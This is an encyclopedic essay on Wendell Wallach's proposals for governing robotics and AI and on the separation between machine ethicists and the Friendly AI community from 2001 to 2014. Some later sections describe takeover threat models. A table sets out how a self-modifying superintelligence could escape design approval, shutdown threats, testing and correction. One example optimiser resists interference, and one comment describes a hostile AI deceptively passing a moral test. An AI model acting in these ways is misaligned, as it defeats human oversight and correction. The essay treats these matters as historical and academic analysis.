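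Weapons were the area where Wallach asked for a firm limit. In October 2010 he and Colin Allen attended a workshop in Berlin that produced the first formal call for a ban on lethal autonomous robots. In February 2012 he began circulating a proposal for a US presidential order, according to an extract from his later book published in Salon as *Killer robots are coming next* (2015). The order would declare that autonomous weapons capable of initiating lethal force violate the laws of armed conflict, so a responsible person would have to be in the loop for any offensive strike. Wallach doubted that inspectors could enforce a traditional arms treaty, because a few lines of code may be all that separates an autonomous weapon from one that waits for a command. The proposal was largely unsuccessful. In Yale Scientific's *Restricting the Robotic Arms Race* (2014), he called it "small potatoes" beside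 the international campaign.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

A legislature could in principle monitor both responsibility and thresholds itself, but Wallach doubted that it would do so in time because of the pacing problem, in which a technology develops faster than the law and oversight meant for it. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) attributes this problem both to a great acceleration in science and technology over the preceding decades and to a slowdown in legal and ethical oversight.

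If a manufacturer updates a care robot's software every three months, and a regulator needs four years to draft a rule, consult the public and defend the rule in court, the software will have changed 16 times in that time. A rule that prescribes how the original software must record a patient's refusals may already be useless, but a rule that the manufacturer must pay for injuries would still work. The pacing problem is therefore most serious for detailed technical rules and much less so for general ones.

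A related problem is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could control it fairly easily but can't predict its social consequences. By the time they discover the bad ones, the technology is often so much a part of the economy and society that controlling it is extremely difficult. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (2019), Wallach gave the example of social media, which was entrenched before people realised that others could use it to undermine democracy.

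The Collingridge dilemma differs from the pacing problem because faster lawmaking alone wouldn't solve it. A legislature that could pass a statute in an afternoon would have no pacing problem, but while the technology was new it still wouldn't know what the statute should forbid. The technology policy writer Adam Thierer, as quoted in Wikipedia's *Collingridge dilemma*, therefore went too far in calling the dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem" with more stress on its social causes and an implicit case for early control.

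The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* contrasts Collingridge's emphasis on the order of events with Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters's emphasis on uncertainty. If the effects of a care robot differ from house to house and keep changing as it learns, people may never fully know them, even with time.

Wallach hoped that soft law would help with both problems. Anyone can propose a standard or a code of conduct, and people can drop it if a later version of the technology makes it unnecessary, so an early mistake does less harm. But there is seldom a way to punish anyone who violates it.

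### The Governance Coordination Committee

Wallach and Gary Marchant, who directs a centre for law, science and innovation at Arizona State University, had complained about these problems for years. Wallach told the Future of Life Institute that one day over coffee they asked each other what they would propose if they had some influence, and they came up with a committee. Wallach's *Ethics, Law, and Governance in the Development of Robots*, a 2014 chapter that ends with a call for more oversight of the robotics and AI industry, cites a first presentation of the proposal on 6 March 2012.

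Marchant and Wallach presented the Governance Coordination Committee (GCC) in *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies* on 21 May 2013, the day after Wallach's talk on responsibility. They published a book chapter with the same title that year and gave a fuller account in 2015 in *Coordinating Technology Governance*, an article for *Issues in Science and Technology*.

Marchant and Wallach began by observing that many bodies may already be working on a technology without anyone coordinating them. In the 2000s, the National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinated much of the American government's work on the safety of very small materials and devices. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, ran a separate project, as did university centres, standards organisations and the International Council on Nanotechnology. The chemical company DuPont and the Environmental Defense Fund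 wrote a framework together. There were more than a dozen significant soft-law initiatives, but Marchant and Wallach thought they never reached the critical mass to make a real difference.

Wallach and Gary Marchant compared their proposed governance coordinating committee (GCC) to an orchestra conductor. Each technology would have its own GCC, and representatives of the committees would meet in a council to compare results. A GCC would follow its technology, collect information about existing and proposed oversight, and look for gaps, overlaps and contradictions. It would bring interested groups together to discuss the gaps and would report in public. For example, a GCC for drones might point out that the Federal Aviation Administration does not deal with privacy and surveillance, then consult companies, legislators and advocacy groups about how to manage and pay for that oversight.

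The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, already ran committees on controversial technologies. Each had 12 to 20 experts without a direct stake, who typically met for a year or two, partly in private, and wrote a consensus report. A GCC would instead deal openly with perhaps hundreds of organisations and not expect them to agree.

In 2015 Marchant and Wallach wrote that no regulatory agency had jurisdiction over the potential risks of artificial intelligence, which left a coordinating body with less to coordinate. They thought this lack of regulation made AI and robotics a good subject for a trial of such a body, since the arguments had not yet hardened as they had over genetically modified food. By 2019 Wallach had counted more than 53 lists of AI principles, so a coordinating body would have had a great deal to coordinate.

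When a GCC found a gap, it would look for a remedy in roughly this order, which Wallach set out in the Future of Life Institute interview:

1. *Technical solutions*, such as a design that prevents the harm.
2. *Corporate self-governance*, in which companies deal with the problem themselves.
3. *Soft law*, which in the 2013 chapter includes certification and partnership programmes.
4. *Hard law*, if the problem needs enforcement that nothing else can provide.

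The earlier versions were less detailed. In their 2013 slides, Marchant and Wallach proposed giving the committee a mandate to avoid regulation where possible. In 2015, they proposed letting it turn to legislation once it had determined that all other solutions were impossible or insufficient. This sequence orders remedies from least to most coercive, without considering how severe the harm might be.

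### Influence without power

The GCC would have had no authority to command anyone, so it would have depended on persuading groups with different interests. Marchant and Wallach were realistic about those interests. The table combines their 2013 slides with their 2015 article.

| Group | How they expected it to behave | What the GCC would do |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Want growth without harm, postpone new rules until a disaster forces them to act, then respond to the last disaster | Report on gaps and propose laws after looking for softer remedies |
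| Regulators | Fear that others will hold them responsible for new harms, and have limited resources | Point out gaps without taking over their authority |
| Industry | Weighs self-regulation against government rules, and may act as a cartel | Offer a guide to acceptable practice, with the prospect of stricter laws if companies do not cooperate |
| Scholars and campaign groups | Supply ideas and act as watchdogs, but worry that others ignore them | Listen to them and include them in discussions |
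| Journalists | Inform the public, but can spread rumours and unwarranted fears | Provide credible information and separate real harms from speculation |

The GCC's main way of putting pressure on industry would be to warn companies that if they did not govern themselves, it would propose laws and agencies that were likely to be more bureaucratic and less adaptable. Marchant and Wallach thought a legislature would look more favourably on such a proposal if the GCC had tried other remedies first.

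The warning works only if companies think the legislature will act. Marchant and Wallach themselves say that legislators tend to wait for a disaster, and companies that have lobbied them will know this. The GCC would therefore have the least influence before a disaster, when its advice would be most valuable.

They also wanted the GCC to modulate the rate of development, an idea Wallach had proposed in 2011. Their article gives several ways to speed up a technology: coordinated research funding, shared infrastructure, standards, test methods, and agreements among companies whose patents block one another. For slowing one down, it offers advice, influence and good relations among the groups involved, which are weaker tools than a central bank's interest rate.

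Marchant and Wallach's slides included "lowering liability" among the subjects on which the committee might report to government. This fits badly with Wallach's talk the day before, in which he told the same conference to limit any dilution of responsibility. Norvig's robot cars are one reason to consider a limit on damages, but a company that knows the most it can lose has less reason to spend money on preventing accidents.

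### A home-care robot before the committee

A hypothetical case shows what the GCC could and could not do. One company builds a robot that helps frail people out of bed, and another supplies software that learns each customer's habits. A home-care agency rents the robots to families, and nobody has been hurt yet. The manufacturer's contract makes the software company responsible for the robot's movements, the software company sells its program without any warranty, and the agency's contract makes the family responsible for supervision.

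If there were a GCC for robotics, its staff would probably notice when agencies began to rent the robots. They would ask who pays if a customer falls, and find from the contracts that no company expects to. They would then look for a public body that could act. They might find that the product-safety regulator can test the robot's arm but not what its software learns later, that the medical regulator has decided the robot is not a medical device, and that home-care inspectors check only human carers. The GCC would then report this gap publicly and invite the companies, regulators, insurers and patients' groups to discuss it.

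Engineers could cap the arm's speed and force, whatever the software has learned, and install a data recorder. These measures would prevent some falls and help explain the others, but they would not settle who pays. The companies might then agree to name a liable party in every contract. If some refused, a standards organisation could put the requirement into a standard for home-care robots, and insurers could charge less to companies that met it.

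If meeting the standard costs a company $400 per robot and saves it $600 in premiums, the company gains $200 by complying. But a company whose contracts have moved the risk to the family has little need for insurance, so it would spend $400 and save nothing. The insurer's discount influences only companies that already expect to pay for injuries, and the original problem was that no company did.

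In 2018 Wallach and Marchant proposed other indirect ways of enforcing soft law. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their public commitments, because this deceives consumers. This would apply to a company that adopted the standard and ignored it, but not to one that never adopted it. A court can also use a private standard to measure reasonable care, even against a company that did not sign up to it. This could help an injured customer if the court was willing to look past the contract. Large buyers can refuse products that don't meet a standard. If a public programme pays for most home care, its refusal might be the strongest pressure available without a new law.

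Without such a buyer, the case probably needs a statute that makes the agency liable and lets it recover the money from whichever company was at fault. The GCC's order of remedies puts legislation last, after three softer remedies. If the participants spent a year on each of those, the robots would have been in people's homes for three years before anyone drafted the statute. By then, agencies might have dismissed many of their human carers, and the technology would be entrenched as Collingridge described. The committee could go straight to legislation if it decided that nothing else would be enough, but Marchant and Wallach did not provide a test for this or a deadline.

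Even so, the GCC would have asked about liability before the first accident. Otherwise, perhaps no one would have read all three contracts together until an injured customer hired a lawyer.

### The proposers' own doubts

Marchant and Wallach ended their 2013 slides with a list of unsolved problems: the committee's authority, legitimacy, influence, members and funding, whether it should be public or private, and to whom it should be accountable. The last was whether the plan was too complicated or "hopelessly naive".

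In their Issues in Science and Technology article, they admitted that influence, authority and credibility depend on one another, so a new committee would start without any of them. They suggested that respected people, such as retired leaders from industry, government, the military or universities, might take on creating a GCC as a personal mission. This would probably get the committee a hearing, but it wouldn't make the committee representative, and a campaign group might distrust a former executive for the same reasons companies respected him.

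Marchant and Wallach thought funding was probably the hardest problem. They considered legislation, a private foundation, industry membership fees, and a mixture like that of the Health Effects Institute, which receives money from both the Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry. ICON, the closest precedent for a GCC, had relied mainly on membership fees of $50,000 a year from companies, which made some campaign groups reluctant to take part. Marchant and Wallach concluded that industry money alone would probably be a bad model, although neutral experts could distribute it, as had happened with some research on mobile phone safety.

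The precedents also did not last. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology ran from 2001 to 2007, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies ran from 2005 to 2011, and ICON was no longer active by 2015. A care robot might stay in use for longer than any of them existed. The GCC was supposed to be more stable, but Marchant and Wallach did not identify a source of funding to make it so.

A governance coordinating committee (GCC) would spend much of its time asking who is accountable for other people's products, which makes its own accountability an awkward question. It might, for example, tell journalists that a danger is speculative, leading them to drop the story, and then turn out to be wrong. Marchant and Wallach proposed an advisory or steering committee that would represent all the interested groups. This would give people a way to complain, but it is less clear who could dismiss the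 GCC's leaders.

Wallach and Marchant replied to the charge of naivety by arguing that governments and private institutions have carried out complicated solutions once they fully recognised the need, though they conceded that this too often happens only after a tragedy. Their reply therefore leaves a strong possibility that a GCC would be created only after the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent. Wallach's own experience was also discouraging. He told the Future of Life Institute that whenever he and Marchant described the model, people called it a great idea and said that somebody should do it.

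### Thierer's objections

Thierer wrote *Permissionless Innovation*, which argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies unless there is a compelling case that they will do serious harm. He reviewed Wallach's 2015 book, *A Dangerous Master*, in *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics* (Technology Liberation Front, 2016). He thought it by far the most thoughtful of the many critical books on technology he had read, and he agreed with Wallach about the value of soft law. His criticisms are therefore more useful than those of someone who objects to any oversight.

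Thierer argued that a rigid belief in the pacing problem is a form of technological determinism because it treats technical change as an almost unstoppable force of nature. Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) repeats the argument. Some of Wallach's language is open to this criticism, such as his reference to an "inexorable march" towards wars between autonomous weapons. But the plan for a GCC is not determinist, since a committee can modulate a technology only if the pace of its development depends on decisions by companies, funders and governments.

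Thierer's complaint about evidence is harder to answer. He called Wallach's claim that accelerating innovation was making people's lives worse the weakest assertion in the book, because Wallach offered so little to support it. In 2011 Wallach had been unsure whether innovation was accelerating. But the case for a GCC doesn't really depend on innovation accelerating or making lives worse. The home-care robot falls into a gap between three regulators because each has a narrow remit, and it would do so even if engineers had taken 20 years to develop it.

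Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, later questioned whether governments should try to close the gap at all. He argued that people misread the gap, because a government that changes its rules for every innovation risks getting them wrong. His argument comes from finance theory, in which the chance to decide later, with more information, has value.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this bears on Collingridge's dilemma. Suppose a rule for care robots is equally likely to be good, with a benefit of 10, or bad, with a cost of 6. If the legislature passes it now, the expected value is:

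0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2

If the legislature waits three years and learns whether the rule is good, it can pass it only if it is. But the robots will be entrenched by then, which reduces the rule's benefit to V. The expected value of waiting is 0.5 × V, so waiting is better if V is more than 4, meaning that a late rule would keep more than 40% of its benefit.

Rinehart's argument is strongest when a late rule works nearly as well as an early one, and Collingridge's dilemma is a reason to think it may not. The calculation also assumes that the legislature learns while it waits, but it will not learn much if nobody records the falls. So people who oppose early regulation still have a reason to support monitoring, as does Thierer, who preferred trial and error to planning ahead.

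Thierer also complained that Wallach never gave a standard for choosing between hard and soft law, or for deciding when precaution makes sense. He admitted that everyone in the field, including himself, had done poorly at this. His rough guide was that precaution makes sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A fall from the bed-lifting robot would be tangible and immediate, and a broken hip can be irreversible for an old person. But falls might be rare, and one fall is not a catastrophe for society. Under Thierer's guide, a legislature would probably allow the robot in homes and leave the courts to deal with injuries. That would be reasonable if the customer could sue somebody, but the contracts leave that unclear.

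He then asked how anyone would know which GCC was the definitive one for a technology, and pointed out that American agencies were already working with companies and other groups on codes of conduct. He feared that vocal opponents of a technology could use a GCC as a "heckler's veto", or that established companies could dominate it. He also asked why later developers should follow old guidelines, and what would happen to them if they did not.

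The fears about a veto and about the lack of penalties conflict, since a committee that can't punish anyone can't veto much. Both could be justified if insurers, courts and large buyers adopted the committee's guidelines, as Wallach and Marchant later hoped. The guidelines would then have real force, and it would matter a great deal who had written them. ICON's experience suggests that domination by companies is the more likely danger, because companies can afford the fees and the staff to attend every meeting.

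Finally, Thierer asked how guidelines could work when innovators can move to countries with looser rules. This is a serious problem for software that a company can sell from anywhere, but less so for a robot that lifts people out of bed, because the customer, the rental agency and the court are all in the same place.

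## Why machine ethicists and the Friendly AI community stayed apart, 2001–2014

Marchant and Wallach designed their committee for technologies that many groups work on without talking to one another. Wallach's own subject was an example. From about 2001, machine ethicists and the Friendly AI community around Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute (SIAI) both tried to make intelligent machines safe for people. Members of the two groups met several times over the next decade, but they seldom discussed each other's work, and there is little sign that they collaborated.

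### Where they met

Nick Bostrom, who supplied much of the Friendly AI community's philosophy, helped start the group in which Wallach became known, Yale's working group on technology and ethics. Wallach told the Future of Life Institute that Bostrom founded it with Bonnie Kaplan and that he himself went to the first meeting. Bostrom left Yale about a year later, and a year after that Kaplan had an accident and Wallach took over as chair. The group covered technology in general, and Wallach didn't mention any joint work with Bostrom.

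Iva Smit, a machine ethicist, also linked the two communities. Wallach met Colin Allen at a workshop she had started in Baden-Baden, Germany, and the three of them began to work on what they called machine morality. Smit also co-edited the volume that contains Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which includes the Friendly AI community's best-known example, a superintelligence that makes paperclips. The volume probably came out of the Baden-Baden meetings, although Bostrom's own copy of the paper names only the book.

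Wallach also spoke at SIAI's own conference, the 2007 Singularity Summit. *Wendell Wallach on the Singulairty* [sic] announced his talk in advance. It was published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank with roots in the transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to enhance people. Wallach was an IEET fellow. *העתיד קרוב לליבי* (2007), a Hebrew blog post, lists the Summit's recordings, including Wallach's talk, "The Road to Singularity", and his panel discussion with Barney Pell and Sam Adams, who both worked on general AI. Yudkowsky spoke twice, the second time on "The Challenge of Friendly AI", and took part in a different panel.

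Bailey (2007) reported on the meeting for Reason magazine in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* He counted about 600 people in the audience and described a dozen or so of the speakers, but not Wallach. He did describe J. Storrs Hall, whom the Andersons credited with introducing the term "machine ethics". Hall wanted AIs to have something like a conscience, because a clever machine that could read its own source code might change any fixed rules. He also wanted outsiders to be able to inspect the code, and compared this to the audits that help keep companies honest.

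The leading people in each group knew that the other existed. In his 2009 editorial, Wallach listed Friendly AI among the names for his own field. But three years later, in their chapter for *Robot Ethics*, he and Allen replied to the complaint that *Moral Machines* had not given Friendly AI its due. They wrote that "two separate groups" had formed to make robots and software safe, the machine ethics community and the "singularitarians", and gave SIAI as the example of the second.

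Allen and Wallach were polite about SIAI. They thought that one of Yudkowsky's projects, a goal system that would remain stable in a very advanced AI, would obviously be valuable for artificial moral agents if anyone could build it. They doubted whether anyone would, and asked what other advances would have to come first. They likewise thought machine learning would be tremendously useful for teaching machines to make moral decisions, but considered this speculative until researchers had more sophisticated methods. They also wrote that recent projects might lead the two communities to collaborate, which they would encourage.

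One version of the wiki entry on machine ethics at LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, described the two fields as "presently disjoint". It mentioned informal efforts to bridge the gap and one obstacle, that some machine ethicists believed in moral universalism, the view that the same moral truths hold for everybody. The entry didn't explain why this was an obstacle. Perhaps the concern was that universalists would expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover those truths and act on them. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence could have any goal.

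Some machine ethicists were more interested. Steve Torrance, who had written for the 2005 symposium, suggested in 2012 that the literature on the singularity was useful because it showed how AI might become much more intelligent and independent, and that this made machine ethics more urgent.

### How fast and how far AI would go

Allen and Wallach thought the two groups had formed around different expectations. Computer scientists were still working on basic problems, while singularitarians believed that somebody would soon build human-like or superhuman systems.

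Bostrom thought that reaching human-level AI was much harder than going on from there to superintelligence. He thought the last stage might take "a matter of days rather than years", because an AI could improve its own source code and design better hardware. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, then visiting fellows at SIAI, added in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (2009) that people or the machine itself could copy the software. One superintelligent machine might soon become billions, and if they all did AI research, each improvement would speed up the next. Bailey reports Yudkowsky's calculation that, through speed alone, a mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds.

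If this is right, safety research has to start before anyone can tell that it's needed. Shulman and colleagues drew that conclusion, which explains why people at SIAI studied the safety of machines that nobody knew how to build.

The machine ethicists started from existing machines. "We're not futurists," Allen and colleagues wrote in 2006. They didn't know whether the apparent barriers to AI were real, and they were interested in the next few steps from present technology. They thought it a safe bet that the disasters in the *Terminator* and *Matrix* films would not happen before the films' "sell-by dates" of 2029 and 2199.

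By 2011, Allen was more openly sceptical. In his essay, he complained that enthusiasts predicted a singularity because computing power was doubling every 18 months. He thought they assumed a great deal, above all that intelligence is fundamentally a matter of computation, which several newer approaches in neuroscience and cognitive science had put in doubt. "Friendly A.I.", he wrote, would need considerable scientific progress on several fronts. Replying to Jonathan Dancy, he added that AI enthusiasts, "for all their huffing and puffing", were too optimistic about what general intelligence would take.

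One could accept all of Allen's points about neuroscience and still agree with Bostrom, whose argument didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Bostrom allowed that it might take much longer than a few decades. He claimed only that there was no good reason to treat the chance of it arriving within some living person's lifetime as negligible, and that even a small chance deserved serious thought because the consequences would be enormous.

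SIAI's speakers and supporters also disagreed among themselves. At the 2007 Summit, the AI developer Peter Voss expected AIs in less than ten years and quite likely in less than five, while Peter Norvig of Google pointed out that world economic output per person and life expectancy were not accelerating. In 2011, a LessWrong commenter defending SIAI's use of donations wrote that general AI was decades away. Expectations about when AI would arrive probably explain why each group chose the problems it did. They explain less well why the groups engaged so little with each other, since SIAI did invite Norvig.

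### Ethical routines and stable goals

Wallach gave the Future of Life Institute a related explanation. He said that one group was designing for fairly simple machines and the other for a very intelligent system.

Shulman and colleagues had set out this difference in detail ten years earlier. They identified four assumptions in machine ethics that are reasonable for near-term robots but might not hold for a superintelligence. The assumptions also matter for oversight, because each supports something an inspector or regulator would want to do. The last column of the table is inference.

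| Assumption about artificial moral agents | What may change with a superintelligence | What an overseer would lose |
|---|---|---|
| People design them, and they can't alter their own design. | It can rewrite itself, so it must not want to replace its goals with others. | Approval of a design, because the machine in use may no longer match it |
| People are more powerful, so they can give machines reasons to cooperate. | It could impose its preferences by force, so it must want what people want for its own sake. | Penalties, including the threat of switching it off |
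| Engineers can test them in conditions close to those of real use. | Its knowledge, abilities and incentives keep changing, so good behaviour in early tests may not last. | Trials before release |
| Engineers develop them step by step, with many chances for people to supervise. | Its intelligence may jump suddenly, which would leave it free to pursue whatever goals it then has. | Time to notice a mistake and correct it |

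Every proposal Wallach made depends on at least one of these assumptions. His governance committee, for example, depends on the fourth, since a committee that collects information and holds meetings can't do much about something that happens in days. If Shulman and colleagues were right about superintelligence, little of the machine ethicists' work on oversight would apply to it.

Shulman and colleagues also borrowed a distinction from the AI researcher and philosopher Gary Drescher. A *situation-action machine* has rules about what to do in particular circumstances, while a *choice machine* has a measure of how good each outcome is and looks for the action that scores highest. Situation-action machines are rigid and cope badly with anything new. They argued that a superintelligence would have to be closer to a choice machine, with values that fully reflect those of humanity. This makes the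 choice of values extremely important, and the Friendly AI community's main technical objection to machine ethics was that a powerful choice machine following a conventional moral theory might do something terrible.

The Andersons' utilitarian program, which scores each action by intensity, duration and probability, can illustrate the problem. Suppose a hospital ward has ten patients who will stay for 30 days. These numbers are invented:

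- ordinary care, with an 80% chance of giving each patient mild pleasure: 10 × 1 × 30 × 0.8 = 240
- a drug that keeps the patients in a blissful stupor, with a 90% chance of working on each: 10 × 2 × 30 × 0.9 = 540

The program picks the drug. In a real hospital this would hardly matter, because the person who enters the list of possible actions would leave that one out. A powerful optimiser would make its own list and search for whatever gave the highest total, which might mean drugging everyone on Earth. It would also try to stop anyone from interfering, because interference would lower the total. If its designers had forbidden drugs, it would choose the next best option, such as electrodes in the brain. The designers would have to anticipate every such option, and the machine would be better at finding them than they were.

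Luke Muehlhauser, who became SIAI's executive director in late 2011, and his colleague Louie Helm published *The singularity and machine ethics* in 2012. Their central argument was that human values are complex and hard to specify, for which they cited moral philosophy and research on motivation and moral judgement, and that a self-improving AI with the wrong goals could be disastrous because nobody could stop it. They compared such a machine to a "Golem Genie", which is neither kind nor malicious and does what its instructions require.

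The Andersons had themselves refused to recommend utilitarianism, and EthEl could choose only whether to remind a patient and whether to notify the doctor. So the objection is strong against giving a conventional theory to a superintelligence, which no machine ethicist in the 2005 group was about to do, but much weaker against a medication robot.

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed building superintelligent machines that value expressions of human happiness. Critics said such a machine would fill the world with smiling dolls. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) called this absurd because it assumed that people can recognise human happiness better than a superintelligence can. He said the machine would constantly relearn what happiness looks like and give most weight to people's long-term satisfaction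 with life. When Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example, Hibbard (2006) complained to him that he had confused it with a failed US Army experiment on neural networks.

Hibbard's answer covers a machine that is mistaken about happiness, but the critics also worried that a machine might know that a doll is not a happy person and still make dolls if they satisfied the measure its designers had given it. Bostrom proposed a more promising approach, in which the designers could ask the superintelligence to estimate what people would want if they had thought for a very long time and had better memories and more intelligence. Muehlhauser and Helm also recommended theories that define value by what people would prefer under ideal conditions.

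Muehlhauser and Helm didn't explain how to build a safe superintelligence. A reader quoted in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’* pointed out that they discussed the problem at length but spent very little time on what a solution would need to look like: "It just ends." The Friendly AI side had a good argument that the machine ethicists' theories were unsafe for a superintelligence, but no theory of its own that was ready to use.

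The two groups' subjects also overlapped more than Wallach's explanation suggests. In their second 2009 paper, *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton discussed machines of merely human-level intelligence that follow consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. Wallach, Allen and Smit had already treated the variety of these theories as a serious challenge. Shulman and colleagues developed the point by listing the theory's "free variables", questions that consequentialists must settle and on which people's intuitions conflict.

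One such question in moral philosophy is whether to add up happiness or average it. Twelve people with a happiness of 0.9 each have a higher total than ten people with 1 each (10.8 against 10), but a lower average. A programmer has to choose one of these measures, or find another, before the machine can act.

Shulman and colleagues concluded in a conference paper that machine ethics must draw on moral psychology, the study of how people actually make moral judgements. Wallach and Allen had already done this in *Moral Machines*, published less than a year before the conference. According to Wallach, the book combined moral psychology and evolutionary psychology with traditional ethical theories. On this subject, the two groups had reached much the same conclusion.

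### Conferences, credentials and Hibbard's rejected paper

Most machine ethicists held academic positions and published in journals and with university presses. Yudkowsky, who had no academic position, published on SIAI's website and argued on SL4, a mailing list about the singularity. His work was easiest to follow through his online posts, which a philosopher who wanted tenure had little reason to cite.

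There is little evidence that academics shut out the Friendly AI community. Bostrom was an Oxford philosopher and had published in Smit's volume. People from SIAI could also get into academic venues when they tried. Shulman and his co-authors presented their work at an academic conference on computing and philosophy in Tokyo in October 2009, and Muehlhauser and Helm's paper was a chapter in an edited collection.

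The clearest case of rejection is Hibbard, who had a university address and did not belong to SIAI. He submitted *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* to the 2005 AAAI symposium. By his account, the symposium rejected it after a "poor reviewing process", although the organisers invited him to present a poster and a short abstract. The organisers may have had ordinary reasons for the rejection, such as finding the argument weak or thinking the paper didn't fit the programme.

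In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard made two complaints about the papers the symposium accepted. One was that everybody who discussed how to implement machine ethics did so in terms of logic, except Marcello Guarini, who trained a neural network. Hibbard thought ethics had to be in the values from which a machine learns, because whatever an intelligent machine learned from experience was liable to override rules written in logic. This was a serious technical point, and it resembles the Friendly AI community's concern with goals. But he exaggerated the papers' reliance on logic, since Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki's program counted emotional words on the web and the Andersons' utilitarian program did arithmetic.

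Hibbard's other complaint was that the symposium had no serious discussion of the practical problems that intelligent machines would cause, such as nearly 100% unemployment once machines could do every job better and more cheaply. He wrote that Selmer Bringsjord had mentioned Bill Joy's warnings only to rebut them. He said he knew of another rejected paper on these problems, by a "well-known writer on AI ethics" whom he did not name. The organisers' account of public fears had left out jobs, which gives his complaint some support.

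Hibbard's paper was also a call for public regulation, stronger than anything the machine ethicists published in those years. He argued that people's rights have gradually become more equal partly because people are roughly equal in intelligence. A person can know about 200 others well, but a superintelligent machine might know everybody, which would give its owner great power over the economy and politics. Hibbard wanted:

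- a public movement, like those for the environment and consumer safety, in favour of regulating the design of intelligent machines
- public money for research, so that projects that followed the rules could outcompete those that didn't
- international treaties
- a watch on the biggest investors, who wanted to trade on financial markets or replace soldiers, with regulation once their machines approached human intelligence

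He presented this as a middle way between Joy's position and that of libertarians who wanted no rules.

The rejection may reflect the organisers' strategy of keeping to practical problems to win over sceptics. A paper on machines that know everyone in the world would not have helped with that. But the symposium also accepted David Calverley's paper on whether machines could be legal persons, so its reviewers didn't require papers to be about existing technology.

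### "Still not impressed"

In March 2011 Muehlhauser posted *A Brief Overview of Machine Ethics* on LessWrong, linking to an introduction and a dozen papers. He had previously complained that LessWrong's members showed little interest in the academic literature on their favourite subjects.

One commenter who read several of the papers before dinner was "still not impressed". The first paper was about a Kantian machine that would act only on principles everyone could follow without contradiction. The commenter objected that a robot proposing to kill all humans might generalise this to the principle that other robots should also kill all humans, "which just means the robot gets help". The commenter also argued that any hostile superintelligence that understood human culture could pass Allen and his co-authors' Moral Turing Test to make people lower their guard. The Utilibot, a proposed personal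 care robot, seemed to the commenter like something that might work with a very small list of possible actions but was not very relevant to Friendly AI.

The objection to the test is strong if the judge is deciding whether to release a superintelligence, but weak if the test is for a hospital robot, which would not be trying to deceive anyone.

Muehlhauser agreed with most of these criticisms, but he complained that SIAI was "not even engaging in that discussion" and asked where anyone had explained in detail why the proposals in the literature would fail. He had the impression that someone like Yudkowsky had not even read the papers, and thought that SIAI was "talking a different language" from professional machine ethicists. The 2009 papers by Shulman and colleagues show that he was overstating this, but there were only two and both were short.

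Other commenters defended the neglect. One thought the literature was worth studying but not necessarily worth citing or rebutting, since rebuttals took effort and might not persuade anybody who could contribute to the right solution. Another denied that SIAI's supporters looked down on everyone else, and argued that machine ethicists were mostly working on a different problem, such as how to keep near-future robots from killing the wrong people. This commenter admitted that SIAI had not made much useful progress on its own problem either, except in showing how difficult it was.

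Even Muehlhauser read the literature largely as a critic. He was planning a book that would explain systematically why the proposed solutions didn't work, and he hoped it would bring readers up to where Yudkowsky had been in about 2004. He also thought he had learned a lot from the quarter of the literature he had read, though when a commenter requested examples, he asked for patience.

Machine ethicists gave Friendly AI little space in return, as the complaint about *Moral Machines* suggests, and Allen's remark about huffing and puffing did not encourage collaboration. In 2019 Wallach said he sometimes saw "a kind of arrogance" on both sides, when one side told the other that it did not understand. He was referring to machine ethicists and the researchers who by then worked on value alignment, so his comment is better evidence for later years than for 2005.

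Friendly AI writers got a harsher version of Muehlhauser's complaint from outside both groups. *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in The New Atlantis, called most Friendly AI theorists' "apparent ignorance" of more than two thousand years of ethics astonishing. In its example, a child asks a friendly robot babysitter for ice cream. The robot would have to weigh her wishes against her diet, whether she had eaten dinner and how sad she was, and no simple rule against causing harm could settle the question. This is fair criticism of the short definition of friendliness that the essay quoted from Yudkowsky, but it doesn't fit *Which consequentialism?*, which was about this kind of disagreement over values.

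The LessWrong commenters' dismissal of the papers was probably as much a result of the separation as a cause of it. This was because they judged the papers as solutions to the problem of superintelligence, which most of the papers did not try to solve.

### Who should act

The two groups also had different ideas about who should make AI safe. This may have kept them apart, but that is an inference, because none of the participants gave it as a reason at the time.

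SIAI was hostile to regulation in its early guidelines. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, quotes its prediction that any rules Congress adopted for AI would be "completely unworkable". SIAI trusted the most advanced AI projects and considered government regulation unnecessary. Hibbard thought that leaving out the political process was a fundamental error.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about this by e-mail later that month. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), Hibbard reports that Yudkowsky challenged him to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe singularity. Yudkowsky said this challenge had defeated every supporter of AI regulation. Hibbard replied that he didn't claim to know how to regulate AI, only that AI would very probably be unsafe without regulation.

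This reply evaded a reasonable question, but the question suits someone who expects a sudden singularity. A legislature that expects decades of gradual progress can begin with a reporting requirement and improve it after each accident. Marchant and Wallach's proposed committee would also have failed the challenge, because its job was to work out which rules were needed. The review boards for AI research that Roman Yampolskiy proposed in 2013 came closer to an answer.

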